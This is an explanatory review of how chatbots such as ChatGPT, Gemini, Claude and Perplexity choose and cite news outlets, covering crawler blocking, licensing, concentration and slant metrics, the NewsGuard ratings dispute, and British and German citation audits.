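# Source concentration and viewpoint bias in chatbot answers about news

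## How a news outlet ends up in a chatbot's answer

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok write their own answers to questions about current events, usually with links to a few web pages. AI search systems search the web, read some of the results and write one answer from them. Google also shows AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results. Readers pick an outlet from a list on an ordinary results page, but AI search software does most of the picking before they see anything. The British think tank IPPR, in *AI's got news for you*, describes AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices". Those choices can send most citations to a few outlets, which researchers call source concentration, and can tilt an answer towards one political side or one country.

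Fairly few people get news from chatbots on purpose. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of US adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did and 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), which draws on the same survey of 5,166 people, puts search engines at 70%, news websites and apps at 66%, and social media at 59%. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), a smaller US survey from July, found that 19% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, close to Pew's 15%. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that even fewer people, 8%, used chatbots for election information.

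The best global figures come from the Reuters Institute (2026) at Oxford University, whose yearly Digital News Report surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% a year before. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents call AI their main source. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* cites the same report's finding that use was not rising in the UK and the US, which seems at odds with Pew's American figures. But the surveys measure different things (use in the past week against use "at least sometimes"), and the Reuters Institute published its report two months before Pew asked its questions.

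Far more people come across AI summaries without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults in the August survey saw such summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. This doesn't mean that 77% get their news from AI. According to the Reuters Institute, Google switches AI Overviews off for some news queries, especially breaking news, and shows a row of publishers' stories instead.

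### From the question to the citation

*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) describes how a chatbot answers a question such as "What did the Bank of Canada do to interest rates this week?" The model starts from what it learned in training, writes web searches, receives a list of pages, reads some of them and cites a few of those. Real systems often repeat these steps, but the order is a good guide to where an outlet can gain or lose visibility.

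The model brings general knowledge to the question, such as what a central bank does, who runs it and which newspapers cover it. All of this comes from training data, the text a model learns from before its release. An outlet has an advantage here if the training data included many of its articles or a lot of discussion of it by others. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) gives some idea of the effect. In February 2026, the two McGill University researchers asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories, without web search. When models could not answer, they often suggested places to look, naming CBC News 1,972 times and the Montreal Gazette three times. Claude models made 71% of all such suggestions, so the result largely reflects one company's models.

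The model then writes its searches, and their wording affects which outlets come up. A search for "Bank of Canada rate announcement" will tend to bring up the bank's own press release. "What the rate decision means for mortgages" favors business pages and personal-finance sites, and any query in English will mostly miss Radio-Canada and La Presse. Models differ a good deal in what they search for. Miyazaki and Thompson found that before the 2026 US Senate elections, Claude looked up polls in 30% of its answers and candidates' positions in only 6%.

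A search index returns a ranked list of pages. An outlet missing from the index cannot appear in the list, however good its report, and an outlet far down the list is unlikely to be used. Republished stories have an advantage. If a news agency's report on the rate decision runs on twenty sites, it has twenty chances to rank, while a newspaper's own reporting has one.

The model opens a few pages from that list. Pages that load without a login or a security check have an advantage. The model chooses based on little more than a title, a short extract and a web address, so a familiar outlet name may itself make a page more likely to be opened.

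The last step is the citation, a link or a named source attached to the answer. Bridgman and Owen ran a second test with web search on, asking the companies' cheaper models about 140 Canadian articles from February 2026. When the question did not request sources, Gemini 3 Flash linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of its answers but named a Canadian source in the text in only 2%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini linked to a Canadian news site in 29% and named a Canadian source in 54%. Which of the two credits Canadian journalism better therefore depends on whether links or names are counted. Prompting can easily change how often models name their sources. When the researchers named the outlet in the question and asked for citations, all four models named it in at least 74% of answers.

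### Training data and retrieval

Retrieval means fetching web pages when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to read. Answers from retrieval and from training data can look much the same, but they go wrong in different ways, and the difference matters most for news.

A model's training data contains nothing published after its training cutoff. Among the models that Bridgman and Owen tested on 27 and 28 February 2026, GPT-5-mini had a cutoff of May 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of February 2025, so without web search even Claude Haiku 4.5 was a year behind the news. On stories from before their cutoffs, the models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of responses. Among those responses, the cheaper models were accurate 37% of the time and the companies' flagship models 48%. On stories from after the cutoff, accuracy fell to 11% and 7%, respectively.

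Even those last figures probably overstate what the cheaper models know, because some of their answers are guesses. The Bank of Canada cut its rate in June 2024, just after GPT-5-mini's cutoff, and the model confidently reported that the bank had held it steady. When a burst main cut off much of Calgary's water supply that month, the model described a flash flood. GPT-5-mini gave substantive answers about 72% of the stories it could not have seen, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted only 7% of such stories and otherwise replied that it did not know. Newer models have later cutoffs, but none is late enough to cover this week's news, so retrieval is the only sound way to answer the mortgage holder's question.

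Knowledge from training is also hard to trace to a particular outlet. Of the responses that showed such knowledge, 92% credited no source. A researcher can't work out from the answer which outlet a fact came from, because news agencies, Wikipedia and a dozen newspapers will all have covered the same event. Most studies of outlets therefore measure retrieval. Training still influences the searches the model writes, the pages it opens and the words it uses, but the citation list won't show that influence.

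### Blocking, paywalls and licences

Companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit sites automatically. A publisher can ask a crawler to stay away by listing it in a file called robots.txt, and this is what crawler blocking usually means. The request has to name the right crawler. OpenAI describes three that matter for news:

| Crawler | What it does | What a block in robots.txt achieves |
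|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collects text that OpenAI may use for training | Tells OpenAI not to train on the site |
| OAI-SearchBot | Finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers | Keeps the site out of those answers, though a bare navigational link can still appear |
| ChatGPT-User | Opens a page live because of something a user asked | Perhaps nothing, since robots.txt rules "may not apply" |

PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed a statement that ChatGPT-User also followed robots.txt. Anthropic also runs separate crawlers for training (ClaudeBot) and search (Claude-SearchBot), according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

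A newspaper can therefore refuse to let the next model train on its articles and still appear in today's answers. If it blocks only the search crawler, it can disappear from citations even though existing models have already trained on its old articles. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a count by the news industry's technical standards body, finds that 41.3% of the sites it checked block the crawler of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and about 38% block GPTBot. Because only some outlets block crawlers, the text open to AI companies is not a representative sample of journalism.

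On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would support a shared robots.txt signal that publishers can use to opt out of AI training. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also back the signal, but nothing forces any of the companies to obey it, as Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. Search Engine World advised publishers to keep blocking GPTBot until the new signal works. At Google, the signal will also cover "grounding", which means giving Gemini retrieved material to answer from, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. A newspaper that uses the signal could therefore remain eligible for ChatGPT's answers but be excluded from Gemini's.

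Robots.txt is only a request that crawlers can ignore, but many sites also use protection services, such as those of Cloudflare and Akamai, that block automated visitors. OpenAI tells site owners to check both robots.txt and these services when its crawlers cannot get in. An outlet may therefore be absent from ChatGPT because of a security setting that no editor chose.

Paywalls make little difference to whether a chatbot reproduces an article's reporting. In the test with web search on, the models reproduced at least some of an article's distinctive reporting in 64% of answers about paywalled articles and 70% of answers about free ones. (Another language model did most of the judging, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.) Bridgman and Owen argue that in most cases the model found the same story somewhere free. It then cites the agency, aggregator or rival that carried the free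 version, and the paywalled outlet gets nothing. A paywall therefore protects a story best when no other outlet has it. In some cases the models cited the paywalled page itself and copied long passages, which suggests that paywalls do not always block them.

Publishers can also license their articles to AI companies for a fee instead of blocking access. The contract may cover the archive for training, new articles for retrieval, or both. By March 2026 the large AI companies had signed such deals in the US and the UK but none with a Canadian news organization, and the major Canadian publishers were suing instead. This might tilt answers towards American and British outlets, but the deals alone are no evidence that it does, because a chatbot may rarely cite an outlet that its developer has licensed. The link between payment and selection is clear only where a company makes it part of the product's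 design. NewsGuard, a firm that rates news sites, is launching a chatbot that draws only on outlets the firm has rated reliable and shares revenue with them, according to the Pew Research Center.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People who call a chatbot's news answers biased may mean that it cites very few outlets, that the outlets it cites lean to one political side or come from one country, or that the answers use slanted words. Each of these faults can occur without the others.

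Suppose Toronto's council votes to cap rents, and a reader asks several chatbots what the cap will do. One gives ten links, nine of them to the same politically neutral Canadian news agency, and sets out the tenants' and landlords' cases at equal length. Its sources are highly concentrated, but neither the sources nor the text takes a side. Another reports both cases just as fairly and links once to each of ten Canadian outlets, all on the left. Counting outlets would give it the highest score for variety despite their shared politics. Replacing them with ten American sites from across the political range would remove the political lean but introduce a national one. A third chatbot links to ten Canadian outlets spread evenly from left to right but writes that the council "finally stood up to greedy landlords", a bias that an audit of its citations would not detect.

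These faults often occur together, since an answer with nine links to one partisan site would probably also reflect that site's slant in its text. But evidence for one fault is not evidence for another, and a lopsided list of sources may not be a sign of bias. If only one newsroom sent a reporter to a council meeting, a good answer about the meeting may have nine links to that newsroom. Judging whether a list is biased requires a baseline, such as the outlets that an ordinary search would have shown for the same question.

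## How researchers score concentration, political slant and place

Researchers who study chatbots' sources start with a long list of links and use a few numbers to summarize how unevenly the links are spread across outlets, where those outlets sit politically, and which countries they come from. The calculations are simple, and most of the problems come from the data used in them.

### Concentration and overlap

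The usual measure of source concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all *n* outlets:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI runs from near 0, when many outlets are cited equally, to 10,000, when all citations go to one outlet. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of outlets, which is the number of equally cited outlets that would produce the same score.

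If a chatbot gives 34% of its citations to one outlet, 8.5% to a second and 2.5% to each of 23 others, the squared shares are 1,156, 72.25 and 23 × 6.25, which add up to an HHI of about 1,372. That is about as concentrated as seven equally cited outlets. But many studies publish only the top ten outlets, which in this example hold 62.5% of the citations. If a reader rescales those ten shares to total 100%, the leader's share rises from 34% to 54.4% and the HHI rises to about 3,272, equivalent to about three equally cited outlets, even though the chatbot's citations haven't changed.

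A reader who has only the top ten shares does better to square them as published and add the results, which gives 1,278. No unlisted outlet can have a larger share than the tenth outlet's 2.5%, so the missing 37.5% of citations can add at most 37.5 × 2.5, or about 94. The true HHI therefore lies between 1,278 and 1,372.

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen calculated HHIs for four AI tools from the top-ten shares in IPPR's 2026 study and compared them with figures for British news use in 2017. The AI tools were far more concentrated than any other route to news. Nielsen warns that the data are not directly comparable, since the AI figures come from 100 invented questions and most of the 2017 figures from tracking real people. He also treats an HHI of 2,000 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The chatbot in the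 example falls well below that threshold or far above it depending on which outlets are included in the total, so HHIs from different studies cannot be compared without knowing their denominators.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the outlets that a chatbot cites:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of citations that outlet *i* receives and x̄ is the average. The formula adds up the gap between every outlet and every other, then scales the total so that 0 means perfect equality and a value near 1 means that one outlet takes almost everything. It has an awkward property. Suppose that the shares in the example come from 1,000 citations, and that the chatbot then cites 25 more outlets once each:

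| Outlets counted | HHI | Effective number of outlets | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 1,372 | 7.3 | 0.36 |
| Top ten only, rescaled to 100% | 3,272 | 3.1 | 0.52 |
| All 25, plus 25 cited once each | 1,306 | 7.7 | 0.65 |

Readers now see twice as many outlets, and the HHI falls slightly, but the Gini coefficient nearly doubles because the new outlets get such small shares. This happens with real data too. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. Perplexity's models relied less on their top 20 news outlets than Google's did, yet had the higher Gini coefficient because they cited hundreds of outlets only once or twice. A high Gini coefficient is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on a few outlets unless the HHI or the top-20 share is also high.

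To compare two chatbots' source lists, researchers often use Jaccard similarity, the number of outlets on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Two chatbots that cite ten outlets each and have five in common score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, even though they share half of their sources. Lists of very different lengths cannot score high: if all ten of one chatbot's outlets appear among another's hundred, the score is 0.1. The measure also leaves out frequency, so an outlet with one link counts as much as one with a thousand. Yang instead used cosine similarity, which multiplies the two chatbots' citation counts for each outlet and so gives the most weight to the outlets they cite most.

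### Placing outlets on a left-right scale

Reading every article behind 300,000 links is impractical, so nearly all these studies score each outlet and apply that score to everything it publishes. This method is crude because, for example, an Associated Press report republished on a hyper-partisan site gets the site's score.

Some slant scores come from experts. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent rating site, scores more than 9,200 sources from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), economic policy positions and social values each make up 35% of the score, while editorial bias and balance in straight news reporting each make up 15%. An outlet can report the news evenly and still score far from zero because of its views. AllSides sorts outlets into five classes from left to right. According to a note on its *Media Bias Chart* (2023),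 the ratings cover only US political content online and concern perspective, not accuracy.

Other scores come from audiences. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched over 1.5 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and counted who shared links to which sites between May 2011 and April 2022. The score for a site is:

P = (r − d) ÷ (r + d)

where *r* is the proportion of the panel's Republicans who shared the site and *d* the proportion of its Democrats. A site that only Democrats share scores −1, and a site that only Republicans share scores +1. The method covers 129,000 websites without anyone having to read them, and CNN's site scores −0.13.

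Yang and colleagues point out that a score of zero is not quite neutral. The average Democrat in the panel shared 74.9 different sites and the average Republican 54.5, so a site with no partisan appeal, shared in proportion to each party's overall sharing, would score about −0.16, slightly to the left of CNN. The choice of cut-offs also affects which sites count as partisan. In his study of AI search, Yang counts a site as left- or right-leaning only if it scores beyond −0.33 or +0.33, meaning one party's users must be about twice as likely to share it as the other's. By that rule CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* are all centrist. The label describes only who shares these outlets. Many American conservatives would dispute it, and they would have a point if it were meant to describe what the outlets publish.

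DomainDemo's scores correlate at 0.92 to 0.94 with three other audience-based sets, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The correlation is 0.77 with MBFC, 0.74 with AllSides, and 0.49 with ratings by paid members of the public. A strong lean should therefore show up on any of the expert or audience scales, but a small one may show up on some and not others.

To score a whole chatbot, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, take a weighted average:

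Slant index = Σ w × slant

where *w* is each site's share of the chatbot's traffic and *slant* its MBFC score. They build a factual index the same way from MBFC's separate rating of factual reporting, which runs from 0 (very high) to 10 (very low). An average hides the spread, of course. A chatbot that sends half its readers to the far left and half to the far right would score zero, just like one that sends them all to neutral news agencies.

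### Quality ratings and state control

The rating firm NewsGuard scores reliability from 0 to 100. Its journalists check each site against nine criteria, and *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists the points. A site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for correcting errors, 12.5 for handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The other four criteria concern transparency, such as disclosing who owns the site. None of the nine criteria measures political slant, though NewsGuard's data include a separate label for political orientation.

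Lists that rate the quality of news sites cover quite different sites. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six of them. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 sites and MBFC 3,216, but only 1,691 appeared on both lists, a Jaccard similarity of 0.17. Where any two lists shared sites, their ratings mostly agreed, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) found even closer agreement between NewsGuard and a list compiled from academics and fact-checkers. Their agreement on which of 1,677 shared sites were untrustworthy was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

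Even when lists rank sites similarly, the same cut-off can label very different shares of them unreliable. Studies commonly call a site unreliable if NewsGuard gives it less than 60. When Lin and colleagues put all the lists on a common scale, 80% of the sites on one list of fact-checkers' ratings fell below the equivalent cut-off of 0.60, compared with 29% of those rated by the firm Ad Fontes Media. A chatbot's "share of unreliable sources" can therefore change severalfold with the choice of list. Running the analysis with both NewsGuard and MBFC, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* does, is a sensible way to handle this.

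State control differs from state ownership, because a government can own an editorially independent broadcaster or control a nominally private newspaper. The State Media Monitor database assesses funding, ownership and editorial control and gives each company one of seven labels. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, group three of these labels as controlled and four as independent. Qatar's Al Jazeera counts as controlled, and the company behind France 24 as independent. The labels can change. In 2025 the database moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. This change raised the controlled share of American state-media pages in the English web text that Li and colleagues studied from 0% to 58%. A study of state media should therefore give the year of its labels as well as the year of its links.

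### The dispute over NewsGuard

NewsGuard attracts most of the criticism, partly because it sells its ratings to advertisers and AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias* reports an analysis by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, in which NewsGuard gave left-leaning outlets an average of 91 points and conservative ones 66. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, objects that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as the conservative American channel Newsmax. The Washington Free Beacon also counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who gave to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who gave to Republicans.

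The argument over NewsGuard's ratings has reached the courts, but the case has not settled whether they are fair. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the company in May 2025 to hand over its records. The FTC's chair had accused NewsGuard of giving left-leaning outlets a "free pass". NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the order retaliation for its journalism, which the FTC denies. The agency dropped the order in April, but a judge refused NewsGuard an injunction and the company appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges have since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company suffered.

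NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, replies that many conservative outlets score higher than their liberal counterparts. In a letter quoted by The Washington Stand, he notes that Fox News outscored MSNBC and the *Wall Street Journal* outscored the *New York Times*. These pairs disprove a blanket rule against conservatives but are weak evidence about averages. Jula Lühring and colleagues in Vienna examined ratings of over 11,000 sources in nine countries. According to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), they found that the database includes almost every site with substantial traffic in the US, the UK or Germany, and that its gaps do not favor either side. They think an inherent bias is unlikely, and attribute the low scores on the American right to many small partisan sites without corrections policies or named owners.

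That is decent evidence that NewsGuard applies its criteria consistently, but weaker evidence that the criteria are fair. Agreement with other raters doesn't help much with fairness because, as Lin and colleagues concede, averaging ratings can't remove a bias that all the raters share. A better check would avoid professional raters, as Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) did in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. They used Community Notes, the system on X that flags a post only when users who usually disagree both find it misleading. Posts by Republicans were flagged 2.3 times as often as posts by Democrats. The study covers people's posts rather than outlets' standards, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to the raters' politics.

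None of NewsGuard's heavily weighted criteria concern who controls an outlet, so a state newspaper like China Daily can earn many points if it makes few checkable errors. The comparison with Newsmax is a good reason to add a state-control label and not to use reliability scores as a measure of independence.

### What "leans left" can mean

In American data, left-leaning news outlets tend to get higher quality scores than right-leaning ones. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) compared NewsGuard scores for news links in a random sample of tweets. The middle half of links to left-leaning outlets scored between 80 and 100, and the middle half of links to right-leaning outlets scored between 30 and 69.5. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) found the same tendency in search results, though outlets on both sides covered the full range of scores.

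The left-right gap in reliability scores has at least three possible explanations, which can all be true at once. Low standards may be more common among outlets on the right. Raters may mark those outlets down unfairly. Or the slant and reliability scores may partly measure the same thing, since an outlet that mixes opinion into its news will look more partisan to one rater and less reliable to another. This overlap would affect partisan outlets on both sides, so it explains the gap only if the right has more of them.

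A chatbot can cite mostly left-leaning outlets without favoring them for their politics. For example, if 80 of 100 left-leaning outlets pass a quality test and 30 of 100 right-leaning ones do, a chatbot that picks at random from the 110 that pass will give about 73% of its citations to left-leaning outlets. To test for a political preference, a researcher can compare outlets with similar quality scores. If the chatbot still cites the left-leaning ones more often, scored quality cannot explain the difference. But if raters mark conservative outlets down unfairly, adjusting for quality will hide a real political lean. Two analysts who disagree about NewsGuard's ratings can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same citations.

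Scoring chatbots with NewsGuard ratings may also be circular. Sibarium reports that in February 2023 NewsGuard began offering its ratings to AI companies to train chatbots. If a developer used them, an audit that scored its chatbot with NewsGuard would partly measure how well the training worked.

A chatbot can score left of zero without scoring left of Google, though headlines tend to confuse the two claims. In Zhou and colleagues' figures for 2025, ordinary search also scored left of zero, and four of the five AI platforms were within 0.05 points of ordinary search on a 20-point scale.

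### What to count

The most basic choice is whether to count links, answers or clicks. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers that each link once to Reuters, and one of them also has ten links to a small investigative site. The two outlets have the same number of links, but Reuters appears in ten answers and the small site in only one. Shares of answers can add up to more than 100%, because one answer can cite several outlets, so they need to be rescaled before calculating an HHI.

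Clicks depend on readers as well as on the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues use the analytics company Semrush's estimates of referral traffic, which show where people went after using a chatbot. But people click for many reasons, and an outlet may get few visits because the chatbot summarized its story thoroughly. The team also calculates an HHI for the sites that have not blocked each platform, weighted by their search traffic in 2022. This measures how concentrated the sources available to a chatbot are, and Perplexity's figure is far lower on it than on clicks.

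An outlet's share also depends on whether researchers divide by news citations or by all citations. In Yang's data, 9% of the 366,087 citations went to news outlets, so an outlet with 10% of the news citations had about 0.9% of all citations. Researchers must also decide what counts as one outlet. Yang groups links by web domain, which puts the *Times of India* and the *Economic Times* together under indiatimes.com. Grouping by owner would merge more titles and raise the HHI.

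The scores also depend on which questions researchers ask and how they combine the answers. If 20 answers each rely on a single outlet, but a different one every time, the HHI is 10,000 within each answer and 500 across all of them. The first figure measures the concentration a reader sees after one question, and the second measures how the chatbot's sources are spread across publishers. Researchers concerned about readers should report the first, but most studies report something closer to the second. Questions about elections also bring up different outlets from questions about phones, and much of what people ask in Yang's data is closer to the questions about phones.

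Chatbots often give different sources when someone asks the same question again, so one run is a small sample. Small samples also inflate the HHI. If *H* is the true value and a study collects *N* independent citations, the expected result is:

H + (10,000 − H) ÷ N

For the chatbot in the worked example, whose true HHI is 1,372, a study with 50 citations would get about 1,545 on average, and one with 20 would get about 1,803. Citations within an answer tend to cluster, which increases the overestimate. Repeating each question and comparing chatbots on equal numbers of citations both help. Researchers should also fix and report the language of the question, the user's apparent location and the account settings, since a British address may bring up British pages.

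The right baseline depends on the study's question. Comparing a chatbot's sources with those in ordinary search results shows what changes when people switch to AI. Comparing them with the public's news habits shows whether they differ from what people already choose. Comparing them with the sites open to crawlers shows whether the chatbot favors certain sites or has few available to it. A pool of rated sites is the baseline most likely to mislead, because raters do not list equal numbers of sites from each side. Of the 8,082 sites in Zhou and colleagues' study, 17.7% were far right and 8.1% far left, so a chatbot that drew from them at random would look right-leaning.

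### Scoring place

Researchers measure geographic skew by assigning each outlet to a country, then dividing each country's share of the chatbot's citations by its share in a baseline such as ordinary search results. If American outlets supply 40% of a chatbot's citations on British news and 10% of those in ordinary search, they are overrepresented fourfold. Large international outlets are hard to assign to one country. Reuters, for example, has its headquarters in London, a Canadian parent company and customers worldwide. Whether researchers count it as British may affect the result more than which outlets the chatbot cites. An outlet's country also doesn't reliably indicate which places its articles cover, since a French newspaper can write about Ohio.

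Within a country, audiences can again stand in for addresses. Yang and colleagues score how local an American site is by comparing the states where its sharers live with the states where all users live:

L = Σ F × log₂(F ÷ B)

*F* is the fraction of the site's sharers who live in a given state, and *B* is the fraction of all users who live there. If every sharer lived in a state with one eighth of all users, the score would be log₂ 8, or 3. CNN scores 0.013, and news9.com, the site of an Oklahoma City station, scores 2.07. A cut-off of 0.243 best matches existing lists of local and national outlets. The score doesn't show which state a site belongs to, so finding that out requires comparing *F* and *B* for each state.

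American political scores work poorly for foreign news sites. In Yang's study of AI search, DomainDemo's scores put Russia's rbc.ru, China's sina.com.cn and France's *Le Monde* on the left only because American Democrats on Twitter shared them much more than Republicans did. The scores don't measure where a Russian business site stands in Russian politics, yet every link to such a site adds to the chatbot's "left-leaning" total. This error can grow as people ask more questions in other languages.

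A single axis can misplace outlets even when the raters are experts who know the country. MBFC's formula gives economic and social views equal weight, so an outlet that favors high welfare spending and traditional family values, a common combination in parts of Europe, can be rated centrist. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) takes a better approach for Iceland, placing outlets by their Icelandic audiences on two axes, left to right and nationalist to internationalist, with the country's population as the baseline. The sources that an AI service found through open web search were to the right of the public on the first axis and matched it on the second. An American scale would have lacked the second axis and taken its zero point from American politics.

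## Which outlets chatbots cite when researchers ask the questions

The simplest way to find out which outlets a chatbot cites is a prompted audit, in which researchers give it a list of news questions and count the links in its answers. IPPR ran one in Britain in October and November 2025, putting 100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews with all personalization switched off. Another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the questions, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. The tools returned more than 2,500 links. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that IPPR counted links in the text of an answer but not those at the bottom, which the tool may not have used.

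News outlets supplied 40% of the sources and government websites 23%. On average, a tool's leading news outlet had four times as many links as the runner-up. The shares of links below come from Tobitt and the shares of answers from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the think tank's own summary:

| Tool | Answers | Leading news outlet | Its share of news links | Answers citing it | Answers citing the BBC |
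|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 100 | Guardian | 27% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini | 100 | Guardian | 37% | 53% | 0% |
| Perplexity | 100 | BBC | 31% | 36% | 36% |
| AI Overviews | 61 | BBC | 41% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Google showed an AI Overview for only 61 of the questions. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in more than half of its answers, but the Guardian's share of news links was much lower because those answers often cited other outlets too. The next most cited outlets were Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times. The Telegraph appeared in 4% of ChatGPT's answers, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none.

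IPPR's headline was that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. ChatGPT cited GB News in three answers and the BBC in none, which is too few to rank the outlets. The Guardian's 58% is based on 100 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 67%. The BBC's 52.5% in AI Overviews is 32 of 61 answers, with an interval of about 40% to 64%. Only the large gaps in the table are well outside this margin of error.

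### Blocking and the missing BBC

The BBC is the UK's most popular news outlet, yet it was absent from two of the four tools. The obvious explanation is that the BBC asks AI companies not to crawl its site. At the time, a publisher could keep its articles out of Google's Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but it could not leave Google's AI Overviews without losing visibility in search. The BBC was missing from Gemini but was the top news source in AI Overviews. Google makes both products and runs the search engine behind them, so poor ranking or a lack of relevant BBC stories can hardly explain the difference.

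The BBC also blocks Perplexity's crawler, and in June 2025 it threatened to sue the company over the use of BBC articles, yet more than a third of Perplexity's answers cited the BBC. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt. It says it also works with outside crawling companies, and has changed its contracts with them so that they respect robots.txt too.

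The BBC's block may also have helped the Guardian, which led only in the two tools that never cited the BBC. A chatbot that cannot use Britain's largest free news site has to cite something else, and the Guardian is a natural substitute because it has no paywall. In January 2026 the UK's competition regulator proposed letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews while staying in search. If the BBC opted out, the Guardian might well lead there too.

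### Whether licensing explains the leaders

OpenAI pays the Guardian to use short summaries and extracts of its articles in ChatGPT, which could also explain the newspaper's lead. Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* names the Financial Times, which ranks fourth in ChatGPT, as another heavily cited outlet with a licensing deal. IPPR worries that if licensed outlets get more prominence, small and local publishers will lose out because they are less likely to be offered deals. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in 2024, its product lead Adam Fry said that partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries" (Poynter, 2024).

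IPPR's data can't show whether the Guardian's contract with OpenAI made ChatGPT cite it more often. The contract does not explain why Google's Gemini cited the Guardian almost as often as ChatGPT did. IPPR also recorded only the final links, so it can't tell whether ChatGPT passed over equally good results to cite the Guardian or whether its searches mostly returned Guardian stories. A large free newspaper that covers politics, celebrities and sport will rank well for many of the 100 questions even without a deal. To isolate the effect of licensing, researchers would need the full list of pages that each search returned, so that they could compare licensed and unlicensed outlets that ranked equally high for the same story. They could also ask the same questions before and after an outlet signs a deal.

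German evidence is more suggestive. The think tank Agora used 675 prompts to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews on domestic politics, foreign affairs, business, climate and migration. Fink & Fuchs' *How AI Chooses Its News Sources*, a summary by a German PR agency, reports that a public broadcaster led in four of the five products. In ChatGPT the leader was Welt.de, a newspaper site that belongs to OpenAI's licensing partner Axel Springer, and it received more citations than the other nine outlets in ChatGPT's top ten combined. The questions were the same for all five products, so the news of the day can't explain why Welt.de came first in only one of them. But ChatGPT may also search a different index from Google's products, and Welt.de may simply rank higher in it. Agora's researchers go no further than calling the partnership a possible factor. (The summary gives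 no test dates or model versions.)

In a second German study, *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues tested whether the chatbot favors licensed publishers. They collected more than 24,000 answers over five weeks, some from the web version and some through the API, the interface developers use to connect their own programs to a model. The Decoder reports that Axel Springer's Welt.de and Bild.de made up about 13% of the references in the web version and 2% in the API. Welt.de ranked first in the web version and 61st in the API.

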